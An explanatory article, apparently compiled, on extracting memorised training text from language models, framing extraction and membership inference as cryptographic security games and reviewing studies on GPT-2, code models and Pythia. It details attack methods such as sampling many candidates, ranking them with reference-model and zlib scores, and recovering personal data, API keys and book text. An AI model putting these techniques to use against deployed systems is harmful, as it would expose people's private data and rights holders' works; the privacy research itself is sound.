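# Extracting Training Text from Language Models as a Security Game, and How It Relates to Membership Inference

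## Language models, memorised text and security games

Training data extraction means recovering text from a language model's training data by only sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Its developers fit those probabilities to a very large body of text, and the finished model can reproduce some of that text word for word. Privacy researchers study extraction as a two-player game, a format borrowed from cryptography. A challenger trains the model and gives an adversary the beginning of a training passage (the prefix), and the adversary must produce the continuation (the suffix). This data extraction game developed from the older membership inference game, in which the adversary receives a whole passage and must say whether it was in the training data. Researchers disagree about how the two games are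 related, and the answer depends partly on how they are defined.

### Tokens and decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a longer stretch of text follows from the chain rule of probability. For a suffix of k tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₖ after a given prefix:

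Pr(suffix | prefix) = Pr(s₁ | prefix) × Pr(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × Pr(sₖ | prefix, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

The probability of a suffix is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the suffix gets longer. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate that if each token has probability 90%, a 50-token suffix has probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a 100-token suffix about 0.0027%. A 50-token suffix with a probability of only 0.1% still needs a geometric mean of about 87% per token. A probability that looks negligible can therefore be strong evidence that the model was trained on the passage.

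During training, developers adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model would be optimal by that measure if it had memorised which token follows every prefix in the training data. The training objective therefore rewards memorisation, even where nobody wants it.

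A program generates text by repeatedly picking one token based on the model's probabilities and appending it to the input. The decoding method is the rule for picking the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) notes that practitioners rarely use it, partly for that reason and partly because the results tend to be repetitive. Most systems draw the token at random instead. In top-k sampling, the program keeps the k most likely tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and draws a token from them. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, then with k = 2 the first two become 0.625 and 0.375, and the others cannot occur. Top-k sampling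 with k = 1 is the same as greedy decoding.

The generation probability of a suffix therefore depends on both the model and the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, it is either one or zero. Under top-k sampling, it is the product of the suffix tokens' rescaled probabilities, which is zero if any of those tokens falls outside the top k.

An example in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this choice matters. The researchers gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and looked for the next 50. The model ranked the true token first for 36 steps, then second at the 37th, where greedy decoding took the wrong token and diverged from the passage. Given the correct 37th token, the model ranked every remaining true token first, and top-k sampling with k = 40 produced the entire suffix with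 probability 16.2%, or about one try in six. The standard test, discoverable extraction, prompts the model once with a true prefix and usually decodes greedily, so it would have recorded this passage as safe.

### Memorisation, and who is harmed by it

Cooper and colleagues use memorisation for any case in which someone can reconstruct specific training data by examining the model, by any means, and extraction for the narrower case in which the data appears in the model's output. Extraction is evidence of memorisation if the passage is long and distinctive enough that the model would be unlikely to produce it without having memorised it. Some memorisation is welcome. A model has to retain the spelling of words, and Carlini and colleagues mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could complete a San Francisco address with a correct zip code. They were worried about the memorisation of text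 that appeared in only a handful of documents.

The best-known leak also came from GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues generated a large number of samples from it, selected 1,800 that looked suspicious, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that more than 600 were verbatim training text. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. GPT-2 leaked this text even though it hardly overfitted, meaning that it did not do much better on its training data than on new text. Its training loss (its average error on the training text) was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text. Researchers had commonly tied leakage to overfitting, but a small gap in average loss can hide a few passages that the model has memorised exactly.

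The person's details were already on the public web as contact information for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still count the output as a privacy harm, because the model reproduced the information outside the context for which someone had shared it. The harm is more direct when developers train on private messages or internal documents, which can include passwords and identity numbers. An attacker does not have to extract such a secret on the first attempt. Hayes and colleagues observe that an attacker who collects several candidate card numbers can often check elsewhere which one is real.

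Memorisation also concerns copyright holders. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given the book's first few words. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the same novel when simply asked to, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of it near-verbatim. Most of the experiments on other books in copyright recovered 10% or less of the book.

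Courts have started to ask for this kind of evidence. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court held that text memorised in a model, not only text in its output, can be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote their paper. In the two American cases they describe, the judges found that training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction of their works.

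### Security games

Whether a passage counts as extracted depends on the definition, which is easy to get wrong. Carlini and colleagues define a string as extractable if there is a prompt for which the model returns that string as the most likely continuation. They acknowledge in a footnote that the prompt may contain the string. Taken literally, the definition makes every sentence extractable, because a user can tell the model to repeat it. They avoided this problem in practice by using short prompts. A security game addresses it in the definition by specifying who supplies each input.

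Cryptographers have long defined security as a game between an adversary, who attacks a scheme, and a challenger, who runs it honestly. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) describes the usual game for encryption. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key and gives the adversary the public one. The adversary chooses two messages. The challenger flips a coin to pick one, encrypts it, and returns the result. The adversary wins by correctly guessing which message was encrypted. Since blind guessing succeeds half the time, Shoup measures the adversary's advantage as the distance between its probability of winning and 1/2. The encryption is secure if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage.

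Many games also give the adversary an oracle, an interface that answers queries of a set form. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, illustrates this with a generator that is supposed to stretch 100 random bits into 200 random-looking ones. The adversary can press a button to receive a 200-bit string, which comes from the generator in one version of the game and is truly random in the other. Its advantage is how much more often it answers "generator" in the first version than in the second. If the generator always returns 200 zeros, an adversary that presses the button once and answers "generator" only on seeing all zeros has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is so close to the maximum of 1 that the generator fails.

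Cryptographers once trusted a scheme because clever people had failed to break it. Rogaway dates the change to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined message privacy precisely and proved that a particular scheme met the definition, under a stated assumption. He thinks definitions are useful even without proofs because they force an author to state what the adversary may do and what counts as success, and he blames much unproductive argument in his field on the lack of them. He also defends definitions that give the adversary more power than a real attacker would have, because a scheme that meets them will also withstand weaker attacks. The drawback is that a win in the game may not correspond to an attack that anyone could carry out.

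Privacy researchers borrowed the players, the oracle and the notion of advantage from cryptography. In the games surveyed in *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), the challenger runs a training pipeline instead of an encryption scheme. It samples a dataset, trains a model and gives the adversary some form of access. The adversary then guesses a confidential value, which may be a single bit (whether a given record was in the data) or a whole record. The game measures the average risk if the challenger draws the target record at random, and the risk to the most exposed record if the adversary picks it.

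Salem and colleagues express advantage on a scale that fits guesses of any kind. If the adversary wins with probability P, and an adversary without access to the model would win with probability G, then

advantage = (P − G) / (1 − G)

For a fair coin, G is 1/2 and the formula reduces to 2P − 1, twice Shoup's figure. The same success rate gives a different advantage when the baseline G changes. An adversary that is right half the time about a coin has an advantage of zero, but one that is right half the time about a random four-digit PIN, where G is 1 in 10,000, has an advantage of almost 0.5. If a value has only one possibility, anyone can guess it every time without learning anything from the model. For ordinary prose, the right G is much harder to state because nobody knows in advance how guessable a sentence is.

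The borrowing was still incomplete in 2022, when Salem and colleagues found no settled standards for writing privacy games and few proofs that used such games. They also found that small differences in wording between variants of membership inference could substantially change the results.

### What a black-box adversary sees

An adversary with white-box access has the model itself, including its weights. Black-box access only lets the adversary send inputs to an oracle, and the challenger can cap the number of queries (the query budget). Oracles differ considerably in what they return.

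If the interface returns full token probabilities, the adversary can submit a prefix and a candidate suffix together and read off the probability of each suffix token, so a single query gives the suffix's exact generation probability without any sampling. Carlini and colleagues assumed this level of access for the attack they called black-box. Other interfaces may list probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step. The adversary then learns only an upper limit on the probability of any suffix token that isn't listed.

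Ahmed and colleagues could see only the generated text, not the token probabilities. An adversary with the same access can still estimate a suffix's generation probability by sending the same prefix many times and counting exact matches, but a suffix with probability 0.1% appears only about once in a thousand tries. The restriction also makes membership inference harder, because many published tests score a passage by the probabilities of its tokens. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that avoids this problem by generating continuations of a passage's opening and measuring how much they overlap with the true suffix.

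The terms "black-box" and "grey-box" are not used consistently. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reserves "black-box" for text-only access, which it says matches the interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and uses "grey-box" where the adversary sees token-level scores. Salem and colleagues use "grey-box" for an adversary with some inside knowledge, such as the model's architecture. In its broad sense, "black-box" means that the adversary can query the model but cannot see its weights. This covers access to full probabilities as well as to text alone, so a claim about black-box extraction is hard to judge unless its author states what the oracle returns.

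### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure, and Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give it a book-length treatment. Let M be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

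Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1 one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11, at ε = 1 by about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by about 22,000, which does not constrain most outcomes. Delta is added to this limit, so an outcome that is impossible without the record may have a probability of up to δ with it. Delta has to be very small, because an algorithm that published one randomly chosen record out of n in full would satisfy the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

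*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) presents the same guarantee as a limit on a tester who sees the outcome and must decide which of the two datasets was used. When ε and δ are small, no tester can keep both false alarms and missed detections rare. This task is close to the membership inference game, but the guarantee's implications for extraction need a separate argument. The formula does not specify what the adversary knows, what it can query or what it is trying to learn, and Salem and colleagues trace disagreements about the consequences of differential privacy to those omissions.

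## The membership inference game and the data extraction game, step by step

### The membership inference game

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes the membership inference game as an experiment with four steps. The game applies to any model that learns from a set of records, such as labelled photographs, patient files or passages of text.

1. The challenger draws n records independently from a distribution 𝒟. These records form the training set S, and the challenger trains a model on them.
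2. The challenger flips a fair coin b.
3. If b = 0, the challenger picks a record z at random from S. If b = 1, it draws z fresh from 𝒟.
4. The adversary receives z, the model, the number n and the distribution 𝒟, and outputs 0 or 1. It wins if its output equals b.

Yeom and colleagues define the adversary's advantage as 2 · Pr[win] − 1, which they note equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is how often the adversary answers "member" when the record came from S, and the false-positive rate is how often it gives that answer for a fresh draw. An adversary with rates of 70% and 40% wins 65% of its games and has an advantage of 0.3.

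Each run of this game starts with a new training set and a new model. The advantage is therefore an average over runs of the training procedure, and it may differ a good deal from the risk to one record in one released model. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) separates these cases by what the challenger keeps fixed between runs. If the challenger keeps the model and redraws only the record, the game measures how much that model leaks about its training set. If it keeps the record and trains one model with it and another without it, the game measures how exposed that record is, averaged over the other data. If it fixes a worst-case combination of the record and the rest of the dataset, the game closely resembles the comparison behind differential privacy. Salem and colleagues collect further variants, in which the prior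 probability of membership is not one half, the adversary chooses the record, or the adversary must decide about all of one person's records together.

The data extraction game builds on a black-box version, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) set out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*.

1. The challenger samples a training set S from the distribution 𝒟 and trains a model on it.
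2. The challenger flips a bit b. If b = 0, it samples a fresh record from 𝒟 that is not in S. If b = 1, it picks a record from S at random.
3. The challenger sends the record to the adversary.
4. The adversary may query the model and the distribution, and outputs a guess.
5. The adversary wins if its guess equals b.

The more important changes are that the adversary now has only black-box access to the model, and the challenger may no longer use an example from the training set as the non-member. The bit's values are also swapped, so 1 now stands for a member, but this is only a change in notation. Query access to the distribution lets the adversary collect more data of the same kind and train its own models.

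### Two ways to score a record

Most attacks compute a score for the record and answer "member" if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss, which for a passage of text is the average negative log probability of its tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss suggests membership.

Yeom and colleagues analysed a version of this attack whose advantage can be calculated exactly. If the loss is never more than B, the adversary answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. Its advantage is then the amount the model overfits, measured as the average loss on fresh records minus the average loss on training records, divided by B. They also proved that a model can leak membership without overfitting. They constructed a rigged training procedure that hides membership information in the model's answers to a few special queries and leaves its ordinary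 behaviour almost unchanged.

Raw loss is an unreliable sign of membership because it also depends on how hard a text is to predict. A standard software licence has a low loss whether or not the developers trained on that copy, and a list of serial numbers may keep a high loss even after training. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tested the loss attack on an image classifier and found that it could confidently identify some non-members but not members. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it was most confident were members. It was right every time on the 1% with the highest loss, which it labelled as non-members.

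The usual remedy is to compare the loss with that of a reference model, also called a shadow model, which the adversary trains on similar data without the record. The calibrated score is the reference model's loss minus the target model's loss, or the average of that difference over many reference models. An easy passage has a low loss under both models, so the difference is small. Carlini, Chien and colleagues extend this idea in their likelihood ratio attack. They train many models, half with the record and half without it, and fit a normal curve to each group's confidence in the record (after a transformation that makes the values roughly normal). They then calculate how much better the target model's confidence fits the first curve than the second.

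They tested these scores on a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 epochs (complete passes through the data) on half of a set of one million sentences from Wikipedia articles. Each attack could mislabel at most 0.1% of the non-members as members. Under that limit, the raw loss identified 0.1% of the members, no better than chance. Subtracting the average loss of reference models raised this to 1.1%, and the likelihood ratio attack reached 1.4%.

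The strict limit on false positives was deliberate. Carlini, Chien and colleagues compare two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same accuracy, but an attacker can act only on the certain identifications. They add that false positives are especially harmful when membership inference is a step in an extraction attack, because the attacker ends up with text that was never in the training data.

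Calibration takes a lot of compute. The GPT-2 result needed 256 reference models, which is feasible for a small model but hardly feasible for a large commercial one. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that even the standard game is often impractical to run as written, because a reliable estimate at low false-positive rates would require training too many models.

### Where the non-members come from

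Yeom and colleagues considered requiring non-members to come from outside the training set, but decided against it because this rule can give the adversary an advantage unrelated to the model.

Salem and colleagues give an example in which one record, x₀, accounts for half of the distribution and m other records share the remaining half equally. The adversary never queries the model. It answers "member" if it receives x₀ and "non-member" otherwise.

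With ten training records, x₀ is missing from the training set with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. When the challenger picks a member, it picks x₀ half the time, so the true-positive rate is 1/2. When the challenger picks a non-member, the exclusion rule lets it pick x₀ only if x₀ is missing from the training set, so the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%. The adversary therefore has an advantage of more than 0.499 without learning anything from the model. For n training records, Salem and colleagues put the advantage above 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ.

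Under the 2017 definition, the same adversary has no advantage. A fresh draw is also x₀ half the time, so both rates are 1/2. More generally, the record has the same distribution whichever way the coin lands, so the adversary can tell the two cases apart only by using the model.

Under that definition, if a fresh draw happens to be in the training set, an adversary that correctly recognises it as a training record loses the game. Yeom and colleagues calculate that the highest possible advantage is therefore 1 − μ, where μ is the probability that a fresh draw is already in the training set. They expect μ to be tiny in practice, but in the example with x₀ it is at least about one half, so even a perfect adversary could not get an advantage much above 0.5.

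Researchers still use both conventions. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) adopts the exclusion rule and calls its game "widely-used", while Ye and colleagues draw the record from the whole population and observe that it will almost always fall outside the training set if the population is large. The choice makes no difference where records are practically unique, but it matters for text and source code, where licences and other boilerplate recur in thousands of files. With the exclusion rule, an adversary can gain an advantage just by knowing which passages are common.

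### The data extraction game

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) defined the data extraction security game in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, a study of models that complete computer programs. The game also has five steps.

1. The challenger samples a training set from the distribution and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger picks a sample from the training set, which consists of a prefix p and a suffix s, and gives p to the adversary.
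3. The adversary may query the model and may perform any other polynomial-time operations.
4. The adversary outputs a predicted sequence ŝ.
5. If ŝ = s, the adversary wins. Otherwise the challenger wins.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues take the players, the training step and the query access from the black-box membership game. They take the task from k-extractability, which they quote from Biderman and colleagues. A string is k-extractable if it is in the training data and the model generates it when prompted with the k tokens that precede it. This is discoverable extraction with the prompt length made explicit. The game covers targeted attacks, in which the adversary tries to recover one particular passage. The 2020 attack on GPT-2 was untargeted because it aimed to recover any training text.

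The game has four settings that affect its difficulty: the passage, the model, the prefix length and the victory condition. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) reused the definition almost word for word in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, and the two studies together give an idea of how much each setting matters.

Repeated passages are much easier to extract. Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2-3B, an open code model, by training it further on a small set of Java files. The model then completed 4.9% of the passages that occurred once in those files, 23.7% of those that occurred twice, 45.1% of those with three occurrences and 63.1% of those with more. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note from earlier work that unusual passages can also be vulnerable. Model size has an effect comparable to that of repetition. In the CodeGen-Mono family, the win rate on one test set rose from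 10.1% for a model with 350 million parameters to 47.1% for one with 16 billion. Longer prefixes help less. StarCoder2-15B completed 45.5% of its test passages when given 100 tokens and 54.9% when given 250.

The victory condition can require an exact match or accept a close one. Both teams also computed BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts. Across the code models that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested, average BLEU and the exact-match rate correlated at 0.967, so a looser condition would barely change the ranking of the models. It would increase the number of wins, because many generated suffixes differ from the original only in trivial details.

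### The two games side by side

| | Membership inference game (black-box version) | Data extraction game |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | A member or a non-member, by coin flip | Always a training passage |
| What the adversary receives | The whole record | The prefix only |
| Access | Queries to the model and the distribution | Queries to the model, plus any polynomial-time computation |
| Answer | One bit | A sequence of tokens |
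| Success by blind guessing | 1/2 | Close to zero if the suffix is unpredictable |

The membership adversary already has the text and learns at most one bit about it, while the extraction adversary obtains text it did not have. Their success rates also have different baselines. Random guessing wins 50% of membership games, so winning 47% is worse than chance. In an extraction game with a 50-token suffix and a 50,000-token vocabulary, a uniformly random guess is correct with probability 50,000⁻⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁻²³⁵, so winning 47% of games would be overwhelming evidence that the model had stored the text.

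But nobody guesses prose or code uniformly at random. Anyone who knows a common open-source licence can recite the next line, and a language model that never saw a particular file can predict much of its boilerplate. The baseline is near zero for a random password and near one for a standard licence. In the membership game, half of the challenges are non-members, so an adversary that relies on predictability will produce false positives, which expose these differences. The extraction game has no coin and no non-members. This avoids the dispute over where the non-members should come from, but it also removes the comparison that would show how guessable the suffix was.

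### One adversary or any adversary

k-extractability describes what happens with one fixed adversary, which sends the true prefix once and returns what the model generates. Salerno and colleagues quote a version, from earlier work by Carlini's group, that specifies greedy decoding. The outcome is then a plain yes or no for each passage.

The game permits any adversary, including one that puts other text in front of the prefix, samples at random, or collects many candidates and chooses between them. Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe the winning entry in a 2023 extraction competition, which generated 100 suffixes for every prefix and trained a classifier to pick the most plausible one. The share of prefix–suffix pairs on which greedy decoding succeeds is therefore only a lower bound on what the best adversary could achieve. Both studies of code models define the broad game but run only the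 greedy adversary.

The version with greedy decoding and the game also differ in how many prefixes they consider. In the version with greedy decoding, a string counts as extractable if the model produces it from at least one of the length-k prefixes that precede it in the training data, so a licence paragraph that follows different text in a hundred files can qualify through any of a hundred prefixes. In the game, the challenger picks one prefix, and the adversary must use it.

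### An example: the alarm code

Suppose the training data contains the sentence "The alarm code is 4821", and the owner chose the code at random, so every four-digit code had a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. After training, the model gives 4821 a probability of 0.02 when it follows "The alarm code is", and gives every other four-digit code a lower probability.

In the extraction game, the adversary receives "The alarm code is" and must output 4821. What it achieves depends entirely on its method:

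- An adversary that ignores the model wins with probability 0.0001.
- An adversary that samples one continuation from the model wins with probability 0.02. This is 200 times the prior, but on the scale of Salem and colleagues the advantage is only (0.02 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0001), or about 0.02.
- An adversary that can see probabilities scores all 10,000 codes and outputs the one with the highest. It wins every time, and its advantage is 1.
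- Greedy decoding may fail completely. The model might continue with an ordinary word such as "not", with probability 0.1, and never get as far as a number. The code would then count as not extractable under the greedy version of k-extractability.

The same model and sentence thus give a win rate of 0, 2% or 100%, depending on the adversary. The adversary that scores all the codes succeeds because it knows that the answer has four digits, a fact that greedy decoding does not use.

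In the membership game, the adversary receives the whole sentence, including the code, and must say whether it was in the training data. The loss on the code is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. This loss alone is not informative, because a model often gives a lower loss to an ordinary word in a sentence it has never seen. Suppose a reference model trained without the sentence assigns every code the same probability. Its loss is −ln 0.0001, or about 9.2. The gap of 5.3 is strong evidence of membership, because a model trained without the sentence would not be expected to favour 4821. The adversary has not learned the code, since it was given the code at the start. A reduction between the games, if one exists, would turn a successful adversary in one into a successful adversary in the other.

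### What the definition leaves open

Step 3 does not limit the number of queries. Scoring every code takes 10,000 queries, and an adversary with only one query can do little better than sample once, unless the interface returns more than the text.

Step 4 allows only one answer, though real locks often allow several attempts. If the model ranked 4821 third among the codes and the keypad accepted three attempts, a burglar would get in, but the adversary in the game would lose. Salem and colleagues describe a related game, based on work with planted secrets, that measures success by how far access to the model reduces the guessing needed to find the secret, so a near miss earns partial credit.

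A prefix may also have more than one true suffix. If two households each wrote "The alarm code is" followed by a different code, an adversary that outputs the wrong household's code has recovered genuine training data and still loses. If the challenger is equally likely to pick either sentence, no adversary can win more than half of the games on that prefix. The organisers of the 2023 competition had checked their passages for such ambiguities, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues could not do the same for code because they lacked the training data of many of the models. They suggest these ambiguities as one reason why code models had lower win rates than models of ordinary text.

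"Polynomial-time" has no clear meaning in the definition. In cryptography, a scheme has a security parameter, such as the length of its key, and an adversary runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that parameter. The extraction game has no such parameter. For a fixed model and suffix length, even an infeasible search through 10²³⁵ candidates takes a constant number of steps, so it counts as polynomial-time. Concrete limits on queries, memory or computing time would make the definition more informative.

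It is also unclear what else the adversary may consult. The membership game lets the adversary query the data distribution, but the definition of the extraction game mentions a distribution and does not state whether the adversary can sample from it. If the training data came from public repositories, an adversary with a search engine could find the file and copy the suffix without querying the model. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found API keys (access credentials for online services) among their extractable samples, and the keys were easy to find with a search engine.

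Finally, the game counts wins without subtracting a baseline. This is harmless for the alarm code, where the baseline is 1 in 10,000, but for a licence the baseline could account for nearly all of the win rate. Yeom and colleagues had earlier formalised attribute inference, in which the adversary receives part of a record and must output a missing part. They defined the adversary's advantage as its success rate on training records minus its success rate on fresh ones. If the known part is a prefix and the missing part is a suffix, this is an extraction game with the baseline already subtracted.

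### How two studies used the game

Al-Kaswan and colleagues modelled their test set on the 2023 competition. They took Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub and cut random spans of 150 tokens from them. They gave CodeGen-2B-Mono the first 100 tokens of each span and kept the span only if the model produced the remaining 50. They then drew 1,000 of the passing spans at random. For the test, they removed the first 50 tokens of each span, so a model had to produce the same final 50 tokens from half the context.

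The largest model, CodeGen-16B-Mono, completed 47.1% of these passages. CodeGen-2B-Mono, which had completed all of them when given 100 tokens, completed 30.3% when given 50. About 40% of the passages were not completed by any of the 13 models compared. CodeGen-16B-Mono completed 93 of the 135 passages that consisted mainly of data, such as dictionaries, but only 296 of the 679 that contained program logic.

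The 47% is easy to misread as the share of the training data that an attacker could recover. It is a win rate on passages that were chosen because a closely related model could already complete them. Let q be the share of all training passages that would pass the selection, r the win rate on those passages and r′ the win rate on the rest. The win rate for the whole training set is

q · r + (1 − q) · r′

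The experiment estimates r but not q or r′. If 1% of training passages passed the selection and the model could complete none of the others, a win rate of 47% on the test set would mean an overall win rate of 0.47%. Preselection is sensible for comparing models, since a test on random passages might produce too few wins to tell them apart, but the resulting win rate can't be generalized to the whole training set.

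Another weakness of the code test is that Al-Kaswan and colleagues did not have the training data for every model, so they presumed that a passage was in it if the model could complete the passage. A passage that is merely predictable would also pass. Their experiment on ordinary English text is more reassuring. It used the 1,000 passages of the competition's validation set, which came from a known public corpus. Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on that corpus, completed 72.8% of the passages, while the largest GPT-2 model, which was trained on a different corpus, completed 1.8%, so few of the passages can have been easy to guess. The code test has no comparison this clean. GPT-Neo, mainly a model of English text, completed 5.8% of the code passages, but its training corpus also contained code from GitHub.

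Salerno and colleagues avoided the membership problem by attacking StarCoder2, whose training corpus is public. They took random spans of 300 tokens from its Java files, kept those with more than three duplicates in the corpus, and drew 1,000. They split each span into a prefix of up to 250 tokens and a suffix of 50. StarCoder2-15B completed 54.9% of the spans from the full prefix. They call the pre-training data "extractable" in their abstract, but they describe no preliminary test of whether a model could complete the passages. The 54.9% is therefore a win rate for repeated Java passages, a more natural group than passages that another model had already completed. It is still unlikely to hold for the whole corpus, because the win rate fell steeply for unrepeated passages in the fine-tuning experiment. It also can't be compared with the 47% from the earlier study, because the programming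 language, prefix length and selection all differ.

They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs on 20,000 other Java files and repeated the attack. The win rate on the original passages fell from 54.9% to 23.5%. This drop shows only that greedy decoding from the true prefix works less often, not that the model forgot more than half of what it could recite. A suffix that greedy decoding misses can keep a substantial probability, as with the Pythia passage described earlier, so an adversary that sampled repeatedly or tried other prompts might still recover some of the text.

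Salerno and colleagues also attacked the fine-tuning data, and they added a baseline that the game lacks by first running the attack on the original models, before any fine-tuning. Given 100 tokens, StarCoder2-15B already completed 30.0% of the most repeated fine-tuning passages. It had supposedly never seen these files, which came from a collection filtered to exclude near-copies of its training data. Boilerplate explains much of this result. In a related sample, 107 of the 120 passages that the original 3B model completed were licence text. After fine-tuning, the 15B model's win rate was 60.9%, so the model had already reached about half that rate before it trained on the files.

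The larger model looks less safe when judged by its win rate after fine-tuning, but the smaller one does once the baseline is subtracted. With a prefix of 250 tokens, the fine-tuned 15B model completed 88.8% of the passages and the 3B model 81.5%. The 15B model had also completed more of them before fine-tuning, and its win rate rose by 47.4 percentage points, compared with 50.2 for the 3B model. At this prefix length, the study's conclusion that small models are more exposed to the extraction of fine-tuning data therefore depends on subtracting the baseline, which is not part of the game.

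## The view that extraction is the stronger attack on one scale

On this view, membership inference and extraction exploit the same leak, and extraction is the more severe attack. Extracting a training passage also reveals that the passage was in the training data, but an attacker can infer membership without recovering the text. Carlini and colleagues rank the attacks this way, calling membership inference the least revealing kind of privacy attack.

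The view rests on attackers' practice and on a short proof. Attackers have extracted text by generating many candidates and running a membership test on them. Conversely, the proof shows how to turn any working extractor into a membership test. The proof is the stronger argument because it covers every working extractor, whereas the argument from practice depends on how particular attacks work.

### Generate, rank, check: the attack on GPT-2

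In the untargeted attack on GPT-2, the researchers had no training prefix to start from and no challenger to check their answers, so they needed a way to tell memorised text from novel text in the model's output. Once they had generated samples, they wrote, "the problem of training data extraction reduces to one of membership inference".

In their first attempt, they generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each from the largest GPT-2, using top-k sampling with k = 40 and only a start marker as the prompt. They then sorted the samples by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so a low value means the model gave the tokens high probabilities. The samples with the lowest perplexity included the full text of the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site, Vaughn Live. Several hundred samples were copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines. Such text was probably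 in the training data many times. Most of the false positives were one phrase repeated many times. Language models often give such text a high probability, although people rarely write it.

Carlini and colleagues then improved both steps. To get more varied samples, they started each one at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens. A higher temperature flattens the model's probabilities. They generated a third set of samples by prompting the model with 5 to 10 tokens of web text.

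They also added five ranking scores. Two compare GPT-2's perplexity with that of a smaller GPT-2, which has less capacity to memorise rare text. A third uses zlib, a file-compression program, to discount repetitive text. A phrase repeated fifty times compresses to almost nothing, so its low perplexity isn't evidence of memorisation. A fourth compares a sample's perplexity before and after converting it to lower case, because memorised text often depends on exact capitalisation. The last takes the lowest perplexity in any 50-token window, which can pick out a memorised passage inside other text.

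The researchers combined three sets of samples with six scores. For each of the 18 combinations, they checked 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked samples. The table gives the number of those 100 that were memorised.

| Ranking score | Top-k sampling | Decaying temperature | Web-text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
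| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Compared with lower-case text | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Lowest 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |

All the scores in a column rank the same 200,000 samples, so the differences within a column are due to the membership score alone. With top-k sampling, switching from perplexity to the zlib comparison raised the number of hits from 9 to 59. This is good evidence that the precision of an untargeted attack depends heavily on its membership test. The hit counts don't measure how much text GPT-2 had memorised, because the researchers checked only samples near the top of each ranking, and the rankings included only text that the model had generated.

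The zlib comparison had the most hits but was worse at finding secrets than the comparisons with the small and medium models. It mostly found common text such as headlines and licences, and only one random-looking string of the kind used for identifiers. The small and medium model comparisons found 13 and 10 such strings, respectively.

### The 2023 challenge on GPT-Neo

An adversary who has the true prefix of a training passage has an easier task. Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022) tested how well such an adversary could do. Entrants attacked GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model trained on a public corpus, the Pile. They received the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 training passages and had to produce the next 50. The competition ended in January 2023 as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and the test set for code models was later based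 on it.

The scoring differed from that of the data extraction game. Entrants submitted their guesses in order from most to least confident, and the organisers counted the correct ones until they reached the 100th error. Entrants could skip a prefix or make several guesses for the same one. To score well, they therefore had to produce correct suffixes and tell which of their guesses were likely to be correct.

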